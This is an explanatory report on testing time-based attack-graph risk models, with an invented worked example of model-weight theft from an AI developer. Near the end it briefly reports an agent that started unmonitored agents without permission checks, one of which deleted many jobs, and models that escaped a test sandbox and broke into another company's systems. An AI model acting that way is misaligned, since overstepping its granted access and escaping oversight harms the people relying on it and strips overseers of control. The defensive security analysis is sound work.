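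Two checks follow. Calibration asks whether about 5% of the organisations with a 5% forecast suffered the event. That isn't enough by itself, since a forecaster who gives every organisation the correct average is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which ones are in danger. A scoring rule also rewards telling them apart. The Brier score, for example, is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A logarithmic score is harsher on overconfidence. A model that gives a patched machine zero risk would get an infinite penalty if an intruder turned out to be inside.

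A DBN's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline assumes the same constant hazard for every organisation. Others are a count of unpatched flaws that attackers can reach, and a static network applied repeatedly over time. If a DBN can't beat these, its extra detail hasn't improved the forecast, though it may still help people think about the problem.

The advantage of even a much better model would be hard to demonstrate. Suppose the constant hazard gives every organisation a 2% yearly risk, and a DBN correctly gives half of them 1% and the rest 3%. The expected Brier scores are 0.0196 for the constant hazard and 0.0195 for the DBN. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 3,100 organisation-years.

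### How many organisations would it take?

A simpler question is whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%. Let p₀ be 0.01 and p₁ be 0.02. Suppose we accept a 5% chance of rejecting 1% when it is true, and want an 80% chance of rejecting it when the risk is really 2%. The usual approximation for the number of independent organisation-years is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

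which gives about 800. With that many, we would expect 8 compromises if the risk is 1% and 16 if it is 2%. Chance alone moves such counts by three or four, so a smaller sample would often leave the answer unclear. One organisation's own history is of little help. Ten years without a compromise rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above 26%.

Undetected compromises increase the amount of data needed. If investigators find only half of them, the two risks appear to be 0.5% and 1%, and the test needs about 1,600 organisation-years. It also needs a good estimate of the share they miss, because a 2% risk with half of the compromises undetected gives the same observed rate as a 1% risk with none undetected.

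A new flaw in common software or a burst of attacks can also raise the risk for many organisations in the same year. Suppose the average risk is 1% and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then 800 organisations in a single year provide about as much information as 90 independent ones, and adding more organisations could never raise that above 100. The test therefore has to run for several years, during which the rates will probably drift.

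It would be hard to get hundreds of organisations to hand over network maps and patch records before any compromise occurs, and then to disclose every compromise that follows. Finding enough organisations would be easier, since Verizon's breach report alone covers more than 13,000.

### Can tested parts and rankings stand in for a full test?

Some parts of these models are easier to test than the whole. Qualys has hundreds of millions of patching records, enough to measure the hazard of patch installation closely. Anyone with good exploitation records can check the 30-day forecasts of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. Red teams can time how long an intruder takes to get from one machine to another. Frequent events also need smaller samples. For example, telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk takes about 70 independent trials.

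A model's overall prediction can be wrong even if each of its parts is accurate. If each of two layers of defence fails in 10% of years, they could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 10% of years, and testing each layer separately can't show whether they share a weakness. Such tests also can't show how often a capable attacker will target a given organisation.

The other reply is that the ranking of options may hold even if the absolute numbers are wrong, and sometimes this can be proved. If break-ins are rare, the daily risk of a theft is roughly the daily chance of a break-in multiplied by μ / (μ + δ), where μ is the intruder's rate of reaching the goal and δ is the eviction rate. Halving the chance of a break-in halves the risk, while doubling the eviction rate reduces it by less than half, so a defender can rank the first option higher without knowing either rate.

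For an intruder who needs 30 days on average, tripling the eviction rate cuts the risk by 54% if the median dwell time is 14 days, which beats halving the break-ins. If the median is 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, it cuts the risk by only 23%. Which measure ranks higher therefore depends on which intruders the defender expects.

A modeller can look for such reversals by varying the rates over their plausible range. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* lists insensitivity to parameter changes among its model's advantages. This insensitivity makes a ranking more believable, but it doesn't help if the graph itself is wrong. MulVAL's forecasts didn't depend on exploit rates at all, and they still put the more dangerous group of machines in the safer category.

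The ranking of patching rules can also depend on which outcome is measured. In one *VulnGym* scenario with a high-effort defender, an attacker modeled on the group APT41 reaches its goal in 3% of simulated years when the defender patches the most important machines first, and in 83% when the defender patches the most severe flaws first. But the attacker has access to more machines on average under the first rule (19%) than under the second (15%). The attacker trained without a defender present, so it could not learn to respond to either rule.

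Checking a ranking against real compromises takes more data than checking a single risk. If one option leaves a yearly risk of 1% and the other 2%, a randomised comparison with the same error levels needs about 1,800 organisation-years for each option. Red teams could compare the options much sooner by attacking copies of the same network, if they can change their route when a patch blocks it.

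## What would the model say about a training run and a deployed model?

No published attack-graph model that includes time appears to cover an AI developer. Recent attack-graph research deals with other systems. Zhang models train control, *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* models a team of sensing devices, and *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* models the spread of malware between ordinary computers.

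A few works come close. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to estimate the expected annual losses from attacks such as ransomware. It assumes that an attack succeeds only if all of its tactics do, so it multiplies their probabilities. But in that work AI is the attacker's tool, and the developer isn't the target. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab, including how it protects its weights, but only qualitatively. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models how an intruder who already controls a server could steal weights over time, but it doesn't include an attack graph or patches.

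To see what a DBN would say about a developer, one therefore has to make up the inputs.

### An example with invented inputs

None of the following numbers describes a real developer. Attackers want to copy a model's weights, either during a 100-day training run or during a 540-day deployment (about 18 months). The inputs are:

- a relevant flaw appears every 30 days on average, so ν = 1/30 per day;
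- the developer installs each patch after 10 days on average, so ρ = 1/10 per day;
- while a flaw is open, an attacker gets in through it with a hazard of h = 0.5% a day;
- an intruder has a chance r = 40% of reaching the weights before eviction, the earlier figure for a 30-day task and a median dwell time of 14 days.

A flaw is relevant if an attacker can reach the machine and, from there, the weights. For simplicity, each flaw lets in at most one intruder, and an intruder who reaches the weights copies them immediately.

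For each flaw, the attacker is in a race with the patch. The chance that the attacker wins is

q = h / (h + ρ) = 0.005 / 0.105 = 4.8%

and the chance of theft by day T is

P(theft by day T) = 1 − exp(−νTqr)

Each flaw has a 0.048 × 0.40 = 1.9% chance of leading to theft. On average, there are 3.3 flaws during the training run and 18 during the deployment, so the chance of theft is about 6% for the training run and 29% for the deployment. The daily risk is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from the length of the period.

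If patches take 30 days on average instead of 10, the figures rise to 16% and 61%. If patches still take 10 days on average but the success rate is 85%, the rate for espionage-length dwell times, the figures are 13% and 52%.

The original invented inputs imply a 21% chance of theft over a year, which is high enough to check against the public record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If five developers had each faced a 21% yearly risk for three years, the chance of no theft at all would have been about 3%, so the lack of documented thefts would count against the inputs if every theft became public. If only one in five became public, the chance of hearing of none would be 50%, and the lack of documented thefts would be weak evidence against the inputs.

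### Why the shortcut is too high over 100 days

The formula gives every intruder the full 40% chance of success, however late they get in. But an intruder who gets in on day 90 of the training run has only ten days left to reach the weights, and a 23% chance of doing so. A flaw disclosed on day 95 adds little risk before the run ends.

A DBN avoids this error by tracking each stage day by day and counting only the probability that "weights copied" has been reached by the last day.

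| | 100 days, shortcut | 100 days, followed daily | 540 days, shortcut | 540 days, followed daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 6% | 5% | 29% | 28% |
| Patches take 30 days | 16% | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Espionage-length dwell time | 13% | 8% | 52% | 49% |
| Both changes | 31% | 17% | 86% | 84% |

(These figures are for very short time slices. With slices of a full day, they can shift by up to about two percentage points, depending on whether the attacker or the patch comes first within the day.)

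With the original inputs, a flaw that leads to theft does so about 21.5 days after disclosure, with 9.5 days from disclosure to entry and 12 from entry to reaching the weights. Subtracting 21.5 from T in the formula corrects most of the error. This reduces T by a fifth for a training run but only 4% for a deployment, so the shortcut is nearly right for a deployment even without the correction.

The error grows as the stages get slower. If the developer installed no patches until the training run ended, q would be 1 and the shortcut would give 74%. Tracking the states day by day gives 20%, because most flaws appear too late for an attacker to find a way in and complete the attack.

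Deployment also starts with the network in the state training left it. With the original inputs, there is about a 2% chance on the last day of training that an intruder is inside but has not yet reached the weights, and there may be unpatched flaws. A calculation that starts deployment with a clean network omits both. Over all 640 days, the risk is 32.5% if the DBN carries the network's state over and 31.5% if it starts again. The gap would be much larger for the developer who postponed every patch, because the chance of such an intruder on the last day of training is then 13%.

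### Which flaws count

Much of the software that trains and serves models is open source and depends on many other packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source language models and found that machine learning packages carried the greatest risk. Denial of service was the most common kind of flaw, at 32.5%. It lets an attacker crash or stall a program but usually doesn't give them access to the system.

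A modeller who takes ν from a count of published flaws should leave out those that can only crash a server. If a third of the 18 flaws in the deployment example were of this kind, the shortcut would give 20% instead of 29%. Even 20% may be too high, because the study identifies packages with known flaws but leaves to future work which of them attackers could exploit. It also covers public repositories, and a large developer's internal systems may be quite different.

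Researchers are now searching this software systematically for flaws. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) looks for variants of known flaws. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) uses fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs until it fails. Both methods could increase the number of disclosed flaws for a while, even if the software is no worse than before.

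Searching for variants may also make flaws arrive in groups. Grouping alone would have little effect, as three related flaws every 90 days, instead of one every 30, would lower the 540-day figure from 29.0% to 28.6%. The danger is that the developer's staff may need longer to install three patches at once, because the example is far more sensitive to patch delay than to grouping.

### During training, the weights gain value

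A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. An intruder can steal one at any time, but an early checkpoint is worth much less than the finished model. A single yes-or-no node for "weights copied" can't represent that difference.

As a rough assumption, a checkpoint's value grows in proportion to its days of training. With the original inputs, thefts during the run happen around day 59 on average, because few intruders can complete a theft in the first weeks. The typical stolen checkpoint is therefore worth about 60% of the final model. If the thief gets only that one copy, a 5% chance of theft gives the developer an expected loss of about 3% of the final model's value.

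If copying a checkpoint is likely to reveal the thief, they might prefer to wait for a better one. On day t, one more day of training increases the checkpoint's value by a fraction 1/t, but the thief risks being evicted that day. An ordinary intruder with a 5% daily chance of eviction gains from waiting only until day 20. If the intruder's dwell time is as long as in espionage cases, the daily chance is about 0.6%, and they gain from waiting until the run ends.

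The 30-day mean time to the weights describes how fast an intruder can work, but a well-hidden intruder may deliberately take longer. A DBN can allow for this by replacing the yes-or-no node with one that records the most advanced checkpoint stolen so far (none, early, late or final) and can only move upwards. The hazard of copying would then depend on the stage of training.

Patching may also be harder during training, because thousands of chips work on one job, and updating the machines that run it can mean stopping the job and resuming from the latest checkpoint. Developers do restart runs for serious problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a bug that caused Anthropic to train a model on examples of bad behaviour. Anthropic went back to a point before the faulty data and trained the final version from there. A pause for a patch should lose less work than that, only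 what was done since the last checkpoint. There seem to be no public figures on the losses from such pauses.

If each patch stopped the run for half a day (an invented figure), patching the 3.3 flaws expected in 100 days would take less than two days of training time. Patching them within ten days on average, instead of leaving them all until the end, lowers the risk of theft from 20% to 5%. For most developers, that would be worth the delay. The trade-off is worse if most of the patches fix flaws that turn out not to matter, and better if the vulnerable machine is a gateway that administrators can update while the run continues.

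### During deployment, the copies spread

To serve a model to millions of people, a developer has to put the weights on many machines, often in other companies' data centres. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's best public model at the time was available through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

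A DBN needs a group of nodes for each hosting environment. The least careful host matters most, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. With four environments, each with the 28% risk of the deployment example, the chance of losing the weights from at least one would still be 28% if they were always compromised together, and 73% if they were independent. The true figure would be in between, and lower where the same patch closes the same flaw everywhere on the same day.

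The number of hosts can also grow during the 540 days. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects its attack surface to increase as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. If the example deployment's exposure rose steadily to twice its starting level, the risk would be 39% instead of 28%.

The value of a stolen copy also changes over time, probably falling as competitors catch up. If it halved every 180 days, the average loss over the deployment would be about 12% of the model's initial value, even though the chance of theft would still be 28%. A developer who spends the same amount on security every month would then protect the model too little at the start or too much at the end.

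Some factors may push in the other direction. The same summary reports that Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes off easier ways of exploiting its models, such as training a rival model on their answers. The start of deployment is also a poor guide to when the value peaks, because a developer may keep its strongest model for itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports on a model that Anthropic had no plans to release. For a model like that, the second period begins with internal use, and the developer may never release it publicly.

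A developer can't revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen password, and a thief with a complete copy can run the model anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that stolen weights might come without any of the developer's safeguards, and that the thief would be free of the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely. Because the theft can't be undone, the example uses the cumulative compromise probability.

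### How security standards bear on the inputs

The usual scale for protecting weights has five security levels and comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research institute RAND. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels by the attackers that each is likely to stop:

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop |
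|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-level groups |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable of those groups |

The levels have no probabilities or time periods attached, so a modeller can't derive h or r from them, but they do indicate which attackers to take seriously. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a December 2026 Financial Times report that the two companies were at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the story. Still, Anthropic's February report says its current standard isn't meant to stop state attackers with new zero-day methods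 or sophisticated insiders. According to the August summary, Anthropic adds that no leading developer meets the higher standard needed to stop them.

The example's inputs understate the threat from such attackers. Suppose a state group gets one zero-day a year that leads to the weights, and can use it for 60 days before a patch exists, about as long as attackers reportedly had with the cPanel flaw. At the same entry hazard of 0.5% a day, the group has a 29% chance of getting in through the zero-day, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary flaw. Adding the zero-day to the espionage version of the deployment example raises the shortcut's figure from 52% to 67%. Halving the patch delay would hardly help with this flaw, since nearly all the exposure comes before a patch exists.

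Other defences can help. The February report lists ten notable controls, and several of them correspond to a particular part of a DBN:

| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | lengthens the time needed to copy the weights |
| A second employee approves access to the weights | adds a condition that the intruder must meet |
| Employee devices run only approved software | lowers the entry hazard |
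| Privileged cloud users log in again every hour | shortens the life of a stolen session |
| Barriers between parts of the network | adds steps on the way to the weights |
| Central monitoring for anomalies | raises the eviction hazard |

An outsider still can't turn this list into numbers. According to the August summary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six.

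The first row shows how much depends on the attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* aims to lengthen covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years. In the example, the intruder copies the weights immediately. If copying takes a further c days and the eviction rate stays at δ, the chance of success is multiplied by e^(−δc):

| Time needed to copy the weights | Ordinary intruder succeeds | Espionage-length dwell time |
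|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 85% |
| 10 days | 24% | 80% |
| 100 days | 0.3% | 47% |
| 1 year | almost never | 10% |

Making the copying take ten days longer would cut the deployment risk from 29% to 19% against ordinary intruders, but only from 52% to 50% against well-hidden ones. Slowing the copying works far better alongside monitoring that shortens the intruder's stay. The calculation assumes that copying is as hard to detect as everything else the intruder does. If a steady outflow of data is easier to notice, the benefit is larger.

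Work on level 5 has started. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first version of a standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for serving trained models, with strict partitions and hardware that lets data through in one direction only. If a one-way link works as intended, it removes an arrow from the attack graph. This is worth more than making the same step less likely, because the benefit doesn't wear off over 540 days.

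### Ways in that need no software flaw

All the percentages above are for attacks that begin with a software flaw. RAND's 2024 report identifies 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. Exploiting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, falls in the first category, while using stolen credentials falls in another.

Another route is an employee who already has access to the weights, who doesn't need to exploit anything and whom patching won't stop from selling them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from US agencies, so they evidently worry about foreign intelligence services. Suppliers are also easy to miss. In April 2026, according to the August summary, contractors used a software flaw in a data-collection platform to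 get a key to one of Anthropic's restricted models, which was reachable for about two weeks. They didn't reach any weights, but a scan of Anthropic's own machines might well have missed the flaw.

A developer's AI agents are harder still to fit into the graph, because they start inside the network with real permissions. The August summary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and staff found out only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake. In a DBN, agents like these have no entry step to prevent, and their eviction hazard is close to zero until something breaks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds that a deployed model's access to internal resources can grow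 over time, so a rate measured at launch may soon be too low. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A modeller can represent these routes with a background hazard of theft that doesn't depend on patches. Its size would be mostly guesswork, but even a guess changes what the model says about patching. Take the original deployment example and add 0.05% a day for everything that isn't a software flaw:

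| | Software flaws only | With other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Patches take 10 days | 29% | 46% |
| Patches take 5 days | 16% | 36% |

Patching twice as fast removes almost half of the risk in the first column but only about a fifth in the second. A developer who looked only at the first column would probably spend too much on patching and too little on checking who and what already has access.

The goal node may be too narrow, because a competitor might want the methods behind a model more than the model itself. An attack graph for stealing those methods could not end at a single machine. RAND notes in a 2026 report on protecting such insights that developers can keep weights in one place, whereas the know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.
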